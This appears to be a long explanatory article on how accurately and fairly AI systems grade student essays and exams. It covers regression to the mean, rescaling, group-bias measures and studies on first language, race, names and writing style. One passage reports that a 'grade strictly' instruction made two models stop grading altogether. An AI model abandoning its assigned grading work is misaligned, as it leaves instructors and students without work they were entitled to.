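An AI system might give 71 to an essay with a human mark of 75 because it compresses marks. It might also do so because 75 was too high. Human marks contain error, and in any class more essays deserve a mark near the average than a mark far above it. The essays that end up with 75 therefore include more lucky ones, which deserved less, than unlucky ones, which deserved more. If the errors follow a bell curve and so do the deserved marks, the average deserved mark of essays with a given human mark is:

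$$\text{expected deserved mark} = \text{class average} + \text{reliability} \times (\text{human mark} - \text{class average})$$

Suppose the reliability of the human marks is 0.7 and the class average is 62. Because of regression to the mean, essays with a human mark of 75 deserve, on average, 62 + 0.7 × 13, or about 71. An unbiased AI system would give them 71 on average, and a researcher who treated the human marks as correct would conclude that it marks good work four points too low. Essays with a human mark of 49 deserve about 53 on average, so the same system would seem generous to weak students.

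The spread needs a similar correction, because marking errors make human marks more spread out than the marks the essays deserve. If the human marks have a reliability of 0.7, an error-free AI system's marks would have a standard deviation √0.7, or about 0.84, times that of the human marks. Random errors would make an unbiased system's marks more spread out than that. At this reliability, a ratio of 0.84 is therefore no evidence of compression, but a ratio well below it is.

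All of OpRaise's ratios fall below 0.84. Claude's 0.82 at Nottingham is too close to that figure to show anything by itself, but Gemini's 0.47 at Cambridge is far too low for human error to explain. The 0.84 assumes a reliability of 0.7, which the study can't check because each assignment has only one official mark. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on compulsory psychology courses that found correlations between first and second markers of 0.47 to 0.93. If reliability were 0.47, a perfect AI system would have a ratio of 0.69.

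The spread of the combined AI marks was about 70% of the human spread at Nottingham, 52% at Manchester Met and 47% at Cambridge, judging by how far the researchers had to stretch the AI marks to match the human ones. Regression to the mean could explain most of the difference at Nottingham, especially as the human marks varied least there, which tends to lower their reliability. It could explain the differences at the other two universities only if the reliability of the human marks were below 0.3.

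The errors on First-class work support the same conclusion. The AI marks for these assignments were 11.9 too low on average, and general under-marking accounts for about 2.5 of that. With a reliability of 0.7 and an average mark of 62, regression to the mean could explain the remaining 9.4 only if the Firsts averaged about 93. The highest human mark in the collection was 95, so most of the shortfall must be real.

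Kay and colleagues' predictions are even further from what human error would produce. At a reliability of 0.7, an unbiased marker would give about 55 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 76 to one with 80. The predicted AI marks were 66 and 67. The evidence from the spread of the criterion marks is less clear. A perfect marker would keep 76% of the human spread if the human marks had a reliability of 0.58, which is plausible for one academic judging one criterion, but would keep 28% only if the reliability were 0.08. The researchers also deliberately chose essays with high and low human marks, which makes regression to the mean more visible than it would be in an ordinary class.

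*LLM Judges as Raters* describes a way to check whether an AI compresses grades without assuming how reliable human marks are. The check requires two independent human marks for each essay. The researcher groups the essays by the first rater's mark, then measures how far the AI's marks in each group differ from the second rater's. Essays that the first rater marked too high by chance are overrepresented in the group with high first marks. The second rater's errors are independent of the first's, so the second marks in that group are on average what the essays deserve. If the AI's marks there are lower on average than the second rater's, the AI is compressing grades. An instructor could run the same check with a few dozen essays and a willing colleague, though a sample that small will only reveal strong compression.

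### Stretching the marks to fit

An instructor who notices compression might rescale the AI marks to match the average and spread of a normal class. Suppose human marks for a class would average 62 with a standard deviation of 8, the AI marks average 64 with a standard deviation of 5, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5. The instructor can subtract 64 from each AI mark, multiply the result by 8/5 and add 62, which changes a mark of 69 to 70 and a mark of 59 to 54.

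The class now has exactly the distribution that human marking would have produced, but the individual marks are less accurate. The typical error (the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight) follows from the averages $m$, the standard deviations $s$ and the correlation $r$:

$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{(m_{AI} - m_H)^2 + s_{AI}^2 + s_H^2 - 2\,r\,s_{AI}\,s_H}$$

For the original AI marks, this is √(4 + 25 + 64 − 40) = √53, or about 7.3 marks. After rescaling it is √(0 + 64 + 64 − 64) = √64, or 8 marks. Other adjustments give different results:

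| Marks the class receives | Average | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks as they are | 64 | 5 | 7.3 |
| AI marks lowered by 2 | 62 | 5 | 7.0 |
| AI marks stretched to the human distribution | 62 | 8 | 8.0 |
| AI marks squeezed to minimise the error | 62 | 4 | 6.9 |
| 62 for everyone | 62 | 0 | 8.0 |

Stretching enlarges the real differences between essays and the AI's mistakes by the same factor. If the AI gave an essay 61 and a human marker would have given it 62, stretching lowers the mark to 57. The error grows from one mark to five, and the student loses an Upper Second. At a correlation of 0.5, the stretched marks are no closer to the human marks than if the instructor had given everyone 62. In this example, stretching reduces the error only when the correlation is above about 0.81.

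OpRaise's data show the same thing. When Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 marks to every mark from Claude, its average error fell from 7.4 marks to 6.7. When they instead rescaled Claude's marks to match the human average and spread, the error rose to 7.6. QWK rose from 0.39 to 0.46 with the first adjustment and to 0.49 with the second. QWK is higher when marks have the right spread, so someone who judged the rescaling by QWK alone would have thought it a success.

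The row with the smallest error in the table has a standard deviation of only 4, which is the correlation multiplied by the human spread. When an AI system can only partly tell good essays from bad ones, giving marks somewhat closer to the middle reduces its errors. By this standard, the combined marks at Manchester Met were, if anything, too spread out, since they kept 0.52 of the human spread with a rank correlation of only 0.39. Their main fault was that they put the students in the wrong order, which rescaling the whole class's marks cannot correct.

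### What a plausible distribution proves

If a set of marks is believable, with a sensible average and the usual share of Firsts, the marking as a whole was not too harsh, too generous or too narrow, but the wrong students may still have got the Firsts. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* with five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order reproduces the distribution exactly, although the best essay gets the lowest mark.

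Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 55 scripts, each containing five short essays, from a physics course at Durham University. Without a marking guide, the AI marks were more spread out than the human marks, with a standard deviation of 11.0 compared with 6.1. They were also lower, averaging 52.4 compared with 66.3. Part of the extra spread comes from pooling models that differed greatly in severity, since the average error ranged from 9.6 marks for Grok to 25.1 for Gemini.

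The researchers then gave the models the guide and five marked scripts, ranging from one of the weakest to one of the strongest. The average mark rose to 64.0 and the standard deviation fell to 4.3. The models' combined mark now differed from the average human mark by an average of 3.2 marks, whereas two human markers typically differed by 6.8. But the rank correlation with the human marks was 0.03, so the AI's ranking of the scripts was almost unrelated to the human ranking. An instructor who checked only the distribution and the average error would have missed this.

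The human markers did no better. The rank correlation between one marker and another averaged only 0.05, so there was hardly any agreed order for the models to match. The scripts may have been too similar in quality, or the task too loosely defined, to rank reliably. Yeadon and colleagues therefore cannot show that the models ranked these essays wrongly, but they do show that marked examples can teach a model what marks usually look like without making it any better at telling essays apart. The same could happen when a prompt states last year's share of Firsts.

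An unusual grade distribution is more informative. If 40% of a class gets a First when 10% is normal, either the class is exceptional or the marking is too generous. An instructor can find out which by reading some of the essays.

### Closer agreement on short answers and code

AI marks are much closer to human marks when the rubric states what a correct answer must contain. *A Preliminary Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Grading Debugging Problems* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots on grading debugging work by about 60 students. The rubric gave one point for finding each bug and one for fixing it, with half a point off for breaking something that worked. The chatbots' marks had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with the instructor's. Their average error was at most 1.75 points out of 18 on a program with nine bugs and 1.4 out of 12 on one with six.

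The chatbots were most accurate on nearly perfect and clearly failing work, whereas OpRaise's models did worst at the extremes. This difference makes sense because a marker can count whether a student has fixed all nine bugs, but there is no such list for a First-class essay. The chatbots made larger errors on partly correct or unusual solutions, and they tended to take off points for typing errors that an instructor might overlook. Only one instructor supplied the reference marks. Each AI mark was the average of three attempts, so a single attempt would probably be somewhat less accurate.

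Yeadon and colleagues found a similar contrast within physics. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, mostly worth one or two marks, QWK was between 0.78 and 0.87 without a model answer and between 0.85 and 0.91 with one. On university exam questions, which usually carried three to six marks and came without solutions, it was between 0.55 and 0.66. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers, so agreement on real students' work may be lower.

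This closeness depends on a correct answer key. When the researchers deliberately supplied wrong solutions to the school and textbook questions, the models' combined average error rose from 8% of the available marks to 32%, because the models often rejected correct answers that didn't match the key.

Marks can be compressed even when the ranking is good. In the same study, three models marked 1,400 scientific plots, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.91. Their total marks had a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points, compared with 21.8 for the human markers. At correlations this high, stretching the marks might help a little.

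A high overall correlation can also hide weak results on particular tests. In *LLM-as-a-Grader*, Byun, Rajwal and Choi (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to grade five short-answer quizzes in a class of about 50. They report an overall correlation of 0.98 with the teaching assistants' scores, but the correlations within individual quizzes ranged from 0.62 to 0.97. The overall correlation is higher than any of the five because some quizzes had higher scores than others, and both sets of marks reflect that. Students care about their ranking within a quiz, where the lower figures apply. GPT-4o matched the human score exactly in 55% of cases and gave a lower score in most of the others.

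Agreement also varies by question type within a single exam. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) tested an AI agent on handwritten university exams and found a QWK of 0.98 for multiple-choice questions and between 0.65 and 0.74 for the four other types. Two individual questions fell below 0.40. For essays, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports average errors of 2.7 to 5.0 points on a 27-point scale. The AI totals fell between the two human graders' totals more often than not for ninth-grade essays, but did worse on twelfth-grade ones.

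Even on a suitable exam, an AI's grades depend on its instructions. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested 171 combinations of model and setup on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students and graded by two people. The best combination had an average error of 1.64 points out of 35, less than the 2.61 points by which the two human graders differed. An instructor choosing one setup in advance could not count on picking the best one. When the researchers added a short passage telling the models to grade strictly, 14 of 17 openly available models had average errors of at least 8 points. One sentence in that passage, "never give partial credit", alone made two of the three models they examined more closely stop grading altogether.

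## Do AI grades treat some groups of students differently?

An AI system can give one group of students lower marks on average without being biased, because the groups' work may differ in quality. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had GPT-4o score about 5,200 argumentative essays by American school students from 1 to 6. Black students' marks averaged 0.71 standard deviations below those of Asian and Pacific Islander students. But expert human raters had also given Black students lower marks, and the average AI and human marks were close for each racial group. They were also close for English learners, students from poorer families and each gender.

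A group gap exists when AI and human marks differ more for one group of students than for another. Human raters can cause this gap if they undervalue a group's writing and the AI system doesn't.

### Measuring a group gap

The simplest measure is the standardised mean difference (SMD), which researchers calculate separately for each group:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average AI mark} - \text{average human mark}}{\text{standard deviation of the marks}}$$

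If a group averages 60 from the AI and 62 from human markers, and the standard deviation is 8, its SMD is −0.25. If every group has an SMD of −0.25, the AI grades more harshly than the human markers, but equally so for every group.

Three other measures start from each student's error, which is the AI mark minus the human mark, and use regression to test whether a student's group helps to predict it:

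| Measure | What the regression predicts | What a group effect means |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy (OSA) | The squared error | The AI is less accurate for one group |
| Overall score difference (OSD) | The error, including its sign | The AI is more generous or harsher to one group |
| Conditional score difference (CSD) | The error, after allowing for the human mark | Students with equal human marks get different AI marks |

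Suppose an AI system is wrong by six marks for second-language writers and by two marks for everyone else, and its marks are too high as often as they are too low. OSD is zero because the errors cancel out, but OSA shows the difference in accuracy because the squared errors are 36 and 4. If the system instead takes three marks off every second-language writer and marks everyone else correctly, OSD is −3. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* requires a system to be accurate enough in every group and about equally accurate across groups, and not to mark any group systematically above or below human raters.

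### How an unbiased AI can show a gap

CSD can show a gap between groups even when the AI has no bias, although it looks like the fairest comparison because it matches students who got the same human mark.

Suppose human marks average 67 in group A and 57 in group B, both averages are correct, and the marks have a reliability of 0.7 within each group. An AI system gives every student exactly the mark the work deserves. Now take the students in both groups whom the human marker gave 62. In group A that is a low mark, so more of these students were unlucky than lucky. In group B it is a high mark, so more were lucky. Their average deserved marks follow from the formula for regression to the mean, using each group's own average:

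$$\text{Group A: } 67 + 0.7 \times (62 - 67) = 63.5 \qquad \text{Group B: } 57 + 0.7 \times (62 - 57) = 60.5$$

The AI therefore gives group A three more marks than group B, although the human marks are equal and the AI has no information about the groups. In general, this false gap equals the difference between the group averages multiplied by one minus the reliability. With a reliability of 0.9, it would be one mark.

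OSD doesn't have this problem, because the AI and human averages agree within each group. Matching on the human mark can also hide a real bias. If the AI took three marks off every essay from group A, the matched students in both groups would average 60.5, and CSD would show no bias.

A second, independent human mark solves the problem. The researcher matches students on one human mark and compares the AI mark with the other human mark. In this example, the second marker's marks would also average 63.5 and 60.5, which would show that the AI had treated both groups correctly.

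### First language

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent study of whether AI marks differ by students' first language. Gayed fine-tuned a version of Google's openly available Gemma-3-27B on 480 marked essays, then used it to score 12,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), with 1,100 from each of 11 first languages. At least two raters from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the test, had marked each essay on a five-point scale. The public collection gives only three bands (low, medium and high), so Gayed compared the AI marks of essays within the same band.

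The offset in this table is how far a language group's AI marks lie above or below the average for their human band, in standard deviations:

| First language | Share that human raters put in the high band | AI offset |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
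| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

These offsets affect which band a student ends up in. The model kept 86% of the German speakers' high-band essays in the high band, but only 52% of the Japanese speakers'. The offsets follow the human marks much more closely than they follow geography; the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.96. Gayed describes the pattern as a gap between European and East Asian languages, but Hindi has one of the largest positive offsets, Arabic has a clearly negative one, and Italian's is close to zero.

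Marker error would produce this pattern even if the model were unbiased, because matching by band favours groups with high averages. The coarse bands would add to it, because a high-band essay can have a human mark anywhere from 4 to 5, and German speakers' essays are probably nearer the top of that range than Japanese speakers'.

A rough calculation shows how much these two effects could explain. If marks in each region follow a bell curve, the band shares imply averages of about 3.6 for the four European languages and 3.1 for the three East Asian ones. An unbiased AI would then show these gaps between the regions, in points on the five-point scale:

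| Human band | Expected from coarse bands alone | Expected from coarse bands and marker error (reliability 0.7) | Gap that Gayed found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| High | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

So the two effects could account for most of the gap. They would explain less if the raters were more reliable. At a reliability of 0.85, the expected gaps fall to 0.09, 0.15 and 0.25. The model also compressed the marks somewhat, which would shrink the expected gaps further. Some real bias may therefore remain, particularly in the medium band.

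Comparing whole groups avoids matching. Gayed's figures imply that the model put at most 66% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with the raters' 61%, and between 9% and 14% of the Japanese speakers', compared with the raters' 17%. These results are not far from those of a perfect scorer, which would also have moved the two shares further apart, to about 63% and 13%, because removing marker error narrows the spread within each group.

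Gayed discusses the coarse bands, but not random marker error, and concludes that the offset could reflect either bias or real differences in quality within a band. Gayed suggests using either the original ETS marks or an independent second rating to settle this. The original marks would remove only the coarseness, since matching on them would still produce a false gap due to marker error. A second rating would deal with both problems.

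The evidence of a gap is somewhat stronger for German speakers than for other groups, because Gayed reports an earlier result by Liu, Qi and Lu that doesn't depend on matching. They tested a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 880 TOEFL essays by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. It gave all four groups higher scores than human raters did, and the difference was largest for German speakers (a standardized mean difference of +0.29).

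Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, found no bias by language, gender or type of task in the automated scoring of a French exam. They compared eight scoring systems built on CamemBERT, a French counterpart of BERT, using 27,683 essays from a certification test with candidates from 88 countries. Language effects appeared only among the 791 essays on which the two human raters differed by two levels. For these essays, candidates' usual language explained up to 20% of the variation in one system's squared errors. The human marks for these essays are the least trustworthy, so the effects may come from the marks rather than the systems.

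Wilkens and colleagues also tested the systems on 961 essays that at least nine people had rated, and again found no bias. This is better evidence than most null results because the human scores are more reliable. If one rater's marks have a reliability of 0.7, the average of nine has a reliability of about 0.95, which shrinks the false gap of three marks in the earlier example to less than half a mark.

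A study can find no difference between broad groups and still miss a problem that affects a few people. One French candidate typed "è" in place of "e" throughout an essay, perhaps because of a keyboard problem or poor eyesight. A native speaker could easily read the essay, but the system made a severe error on it.

### English learners in American schools

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared a trained scoring engine called PEG with three prompted language models on 541 essays by third and fourth graders. The prompts included a rubric and five marked essays. An asterisk marks the statistically significant group effects:

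| | PEG | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWK for English learners | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| QWK for other students | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Extra squared error for English learners (OSA) | 6.3* | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Extra variation explained by group (CSD) | 0.6% | 1.0%* | 0.9%* | 1.6%* |

All four systems agreed less closely with human raters on English learners' essays than on other students' essays. PEG's agreement was lower because it made larger errors on English learners' essays. GPT-4o's errors were about the same size for both groups, so its lower quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, must be mainly because English learners' marks were less spread out. When marks vary less, errors of the same size lower QWK more. An instructor who compared only the QWK figures would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o was less accurate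 for English learners.

The CSD effects are small, and the study doesn't show whether English learners gained or lost by them, because Huang and Wilson calculated OSD from the size of each error without its sign and based CSD on that measure. For the same reason, PEG's significant OSD of 0.69 means that its errors were about 0.7 points larger for English learners on a scale from 6 to 30, but those errors could have raised or lowered their scores.

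Training data matters for engines that learn from marked work. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained BERT to score short answers to 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test, each worth up to two marks. For questions with about 30,000 answers by English learners, human markers put English learners a median of 0.539 marks behind other students. An engine trained on the natural mix of students put them 0.543 behind, a negligible 0.004 more than the human markers did.

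The results for smaller training sets are less reassuring. Guo and colleagues report no significant change in the gap on the questions with about 1,000 answers by English learners, but there were only five such questions. With five questions, the smallest *p* value their test can produce is 0.0625, so the result could not have been significant at the usual 0.05 level, however much the engine had changed the gap.

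With about 200 answers by English learners, the gap between the two groups fell from 0.49 marks under human grading to 0.37 with an engine trained on equal numbers from both groups, and to 0.14 with one trained only on English learners. The smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because the second engine gave the correct mark to just 54% of answers, and a system that barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones will give every group similar marks.

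On the state test that Guo and colleagues studied, *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) reports that trained engines mark high-scoring English learners too low, and attributes this to having too few such students in the training data. Despite the apparent contradiction, both papers' findings can be true, because an engine can get a group's average right while marking its best students too low. Regression to the mean may also contribute to the low marks, because English learners have a lower average, but the effect should be small on short science answers.

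### Can a model tell who wrote an essay?

Deleting the name from an essay doesn't always hide the student's background, whether a person or an AI grades it. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's first language and gender from about 5,600 student essays. GPT-4o also scored the essays from 1 to 6 in separate sessions.

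GPT-4o nearly always offered a guess about whether a student was a native speaker of English, and was right 82% of the time on average. But about 90% of the students were native speakers, so on five of the six essay topics, answering "native" every time would have been right more often. On the sixth, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native". On gender, it usually said it was uncertain, but was right about 92% of the time when it did answer.

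GPT-4o's scoring errors were on average 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers among students whose language background it guessed correctly, and 0.04 points smaller among the rest. Yang and colleagues conclude that bias is greater when the model recognises a student's background.

The result doesn't show that recognition causes the errors. The non-native speakers whom GPT-4o recognised probably made more mistakes in English than those it classified as native speakers, so the comparison is partly between weaker and stronger writing. A model that couldn't detect students' backgrounds but was less accurate on weak essays could produce the same result.

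### Race and ethnicity

The best-known result on race comes from a 2024 test of GPT-4o. According to The Hechinger Report, Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had the model score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12 on a six-point scale. The prompt included the rubric but no marked examples, and didn't mention the students' race. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 for human graders. It scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the human graders did, and white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower.

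Compression of the score range could explain the extra loss, because Asian Americans had the highest human marks. Human raters put them 0.6 points above the overall average, and GPT-4o put them 0.4 above it. A system that shrank every difference by a third would produce this result even if it gave equally good essays the same score. GPT-4o also gave only three essays a 6, while the human raters gave that score to 732.

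But compression should also have lowered white students' scores more than Black students' scores. In other essays from the same collection, white students averaged about half a point more than Black students, so they should have lost nearly 0.2 points more, but both groups lost about the same amount. Compression is therefore probably only part of the explanation, and Johnson and Zhang did not know the cause.

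The prompt may matter too. Burleigh and colleagues used the same model, but gave it a sample essay for each score and the share of essays that had received each score. They found no significant difference between AI and human marks for Asian and Pacific Islander students. Their essays also differed, so the prompt may not be what removed the penalty.

ETS returned to the subject in August 2026 with a different kind of system. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 10,875 essays and tested it on another 2,000. Its marks were too high for every group:

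| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training essays | 4% | 17% | 28% | 4% | 47% |
| SMD | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| QWK | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Badola and colleagues write that the engine becomes biased towards features associated with white students, who make up nearly half the training data. The QWK figures fit that description, but the SMDs don't. The engine inflated white students' scores the least, and the highest and lowest SMDs differ by only 0.03.

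The researchers then added essays that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had written to imitate students from the other groups. This cut the overall SMD from 0.15 to between −0.01 and 0.06, depending on the set of synthetic essays. It mostly corrected the overall generosity of the grades rather than gaps between groups. With one set of GPT-4o essays, the SMDs ranged from 0.02 for Hispanic students to 0.09 for Black students, so the difference between groups grew even as the average error fell. Some groups were small, with only 98 Asian students in the test set, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

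The experiment also tested whether the models could infer students' race from five sample essays. They mostly couldn't. GPT-4 tended to answer "Asian" and GPT-4o tended to answer "White", regardless of the essays.

### Names and labels on identical work

Several researchers have tested AI systems by putting different names or labels on identical work, a method that does not rely on imperfect human marks.

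*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 on four documents, including a sample exam answer and part of a book, changing only the filename. Each model scored every version 152 times for writing quality, from 0 to 10. Claude and Gemini scored a document on average 0.05 points lower with "Chen" in the filename than with "Sergey", while GPT showed no difference.

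Effects on individual documents are larger than these averages. Gemini gave Chen 0.24 points more than Sergey for the exam answer but 0.35 less for the book extract. Chen scored significantly lower in five of the twelve combinations of model and document and significantly higher in three. An audit that reported only the average would miss most of this variation, which matters because each student is graded on a particular essay.

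The effects are still small compared with the AI errors on university essays described earlier. Popov wrote all four documents and used one name of each kind, so the study can't show whether the models respond to ethnicity or to those two names. When Popov repeated one comparison of labels but uploaded the documents as files, the marks and the effect of the label both changed.

Explicitly stating a student's background may raise the grade. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (Warr, Oster and Isaac, 2023) gave ChatGPT identical passages with different descriptions of the student, and ChatGPT scored them higher when the description mentioned race. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 score writing by 652 teenagers on a 100-point scale. Adding demographic information raised scores by about 2.2 points, while adding a rubric lowered them by about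 3.

The paper interprets the increase as a possible overcorrection in favour of marginalised students, but its figures give little support for this. White students gained 1.7 points, Hispanic students 1.8 and mixed-race students 2.2, while the changes for Black and Asian students were not significant. The summary reports no test of whether any group gained more than another. A simpler explanation is that the models grade more leniently when they receive personal details of any kind.

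Clues about family income can affect marks even in mathematics. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* gave eight older models two versions of the same work, with four of six answers correct. One version mentioned an expensive supermarket, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other mentioned a discount shop and a pickup truck. Each model graded both versions 30 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the wealthier-sounding student 10 more points out of 100, and GPT-4 Turbo gave 2 more. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. The other five models gave both students full marks for work that deserved 67%, so the test could not have detected a bias in them.

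Labels also change written feedback, which many of these experiments measure instead of marks. In the Stanford study *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), four language models commented on 600 middle-school essays with and without descriptions of the writer. They gave more praise to essays labelled as the work of Black students, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism*. Gendered words within an essay can also affect the comments. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found small to medium differences when "he" was replaced with "she", with more directives for essays containing female words. Neither finding shows that marks would change, but students have less chance to improve if they get praise where criticism would help.

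Education Week (2026) explains that a language model treats everything in the prompt as relevant, so it won't ignore a Spanish-sounding name as a teacher can. But the earlier experiments on human graders suggest that teachers often don't ignore names either. Removing the name and any description of the student before marking is a sensible precaution whether a teacher or a model does the marking.

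### Findings that recur and findings that reverse

Several studies found that gender has little effect on AI marks. Burleigh and colleagues found that the average AI marks for boys and girls differed by only 0.08 standard deviations. In Yang and colleagues' study, gender explained less than 1% of the variation in GPT-4o's errors wherever its effect was significant, and Wilkens and colleagues found no gender bias in any of their eight systems. Two models from different companies gave the generous marks to German speakers, though both graded essays from the same TOEFL collection.

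Some automated graders have marked Asian students generously and others harshly. The Hechinger Report notes that an older ETS engine, e-rater, gave TOEFL candidates from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human raters did, perhaps because some candidates had memorised well-structured but off-topic paragraphs. A BERT-based engine from 2021 also graded Asian Americans generously, whereas GPT-4o graded them more harshly in 2024. The TOEFL candidates and the Asian Americans are different groups, since many Asian Americans grew up speaking English, and the tasks also differed.

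The direction of bias can change even between versions of one model, according to research on AI decisions about which students to select, cited in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). An instructor who found last year that a system graded a group two marks too low can't assume that adding two marks will correct this year's grades. If the newer version grades that group two marks too high, adding two more would double the error.

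## What besides the quality of the work changes an AI grade?

An AI grade can depend on how a student writes, how the instructor words the prompt and which other students' work is in the same chat. Whether writing style can fairly affect the grade depends on the rubric.

Suppose a student writes a chatty essay on the causes of the First World War and sometimes leaves out "a" or "the". A marker gives the argument 72, the evidence 68 and the language 50. A history course that weights argument and evidence equally would give the essay 70, a First. A course in academic writing that weights argument at 30%, evidence at 30% and language at 40% would give it 62, an Upper Second. Both marks are fair, but if an AI system gives the essay 62 under the history rubric, the student has lost eight marks for language, which that rubric doesn't count.

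### Changing the style but not the content

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw tested whether AI graders take off points for writing style. They wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing, then made three altered versions of every answer: one with grammar errors, one in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides") and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two openly available models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all the versions from 1 to 10. Every prompt included instructions not to take off points for grammar, style or informal language.

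Both models took points off the essays anyway. The table gives the average loss, with the effect size (Cohen's *d*) in brackets:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 (1.19) | 0.30 (0.64) |
| Informal language | 1.90 (4.25) | 1.20 (2.29) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (2.30) | 0.90 (2.92) |

The figures show that the researchers calculated the effect size by dividing the average loss by how much the loss varied from essay to essay. A high value such as 4.25 therefore means that nearly every essay lost about the same amount. Qwen's result for non-native phrasing, for example, is only possible if 18 of the 20 essays lost one point and the other two lost nothing. By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large, but for a student the loss in points matters more, and almost two points out of ten is a lot.

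Style had little effect in the other subjects. The only significant result was Qwen's penalty of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics (*d* = 0.59), and the largest effect in programming was 0.15 points. A model can check whether *x* = 4 regardless of how the student phrases the answer. But both models gave most of the mathematics answers nearly full marks, so the test might have missed a bias that affects weaker answers.

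The experiment doesn't show whether telling a model to ignore style helps, because every prompt included that instruction. The penalty remained despite the instruction, but it might have been larger without it.

Some of the penalty may also be deserved, because slang can make an argument less precise. The researchers wrote the altered versions themselves and report no independent check that the essays were still equally good. Grammar errors, the change least likely to damage an argument, lowered grades the least. Even so, damaged arguments alone can't easily explain such a consistent penalty, which would hurt students who write in a second language most.

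A model can also deduct too many marks for language errors even when the rubric does grade language. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five openly available models on essays from three public collections. The models often gave lower marks than human raters for grammar and conventions such as punctuation.

### Length, vocabulary and sentence complexity

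In May 2026, OpRaise reported that AI systems gave higher marks to psychology essays that were longer and had a more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more connecting words. Human marks appeared almost unrelated to these features.

The full analysis in October changed this picture. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of 608 assignments and combined those that tend to occur together into six broader components. Three of these predicted the AI marks. Their published coefficients imply the following differences for an assignment that is one standard deviation above average on a component:

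| Component | Human mark | Combined AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Rich and varied vocabulary | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| Complex sentences | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Length and density of information | +2.3 | +1.9 |

Human markers also gave higher marks to longer work and richer vocabulary. Sentence complexity was the only feature linked to AI marks but not human marks, and the difference was less than one mark. The cohesion component predicted neither set of marks. The May result for connectedness could partly reflect length, because it included a count of connecting words, and longer essays contain more of them.

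These features still explain much more of the variation in AI marks, which are less spread out, than in human marks. Together with the student's university, the six components explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks but only 11% in the human marks. Random error lowers the human figure because the text can't predict it. If the human marks had a reliability of 0.7, the 11% would rise to about 16%, still only half the figure for the models.

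AI marks also varied with the type of assignment. At Manchester Metropolitan University, the combined AI mark was on average 6.0 marks below the human mark for research reports but only 1.4 below it for coursework essays. All three models marked the reports 5 to 7 marks lower than the human markers did. Corsi and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs repeating. But a difference this large would matter on a module that lets students choose between an essay and a report.

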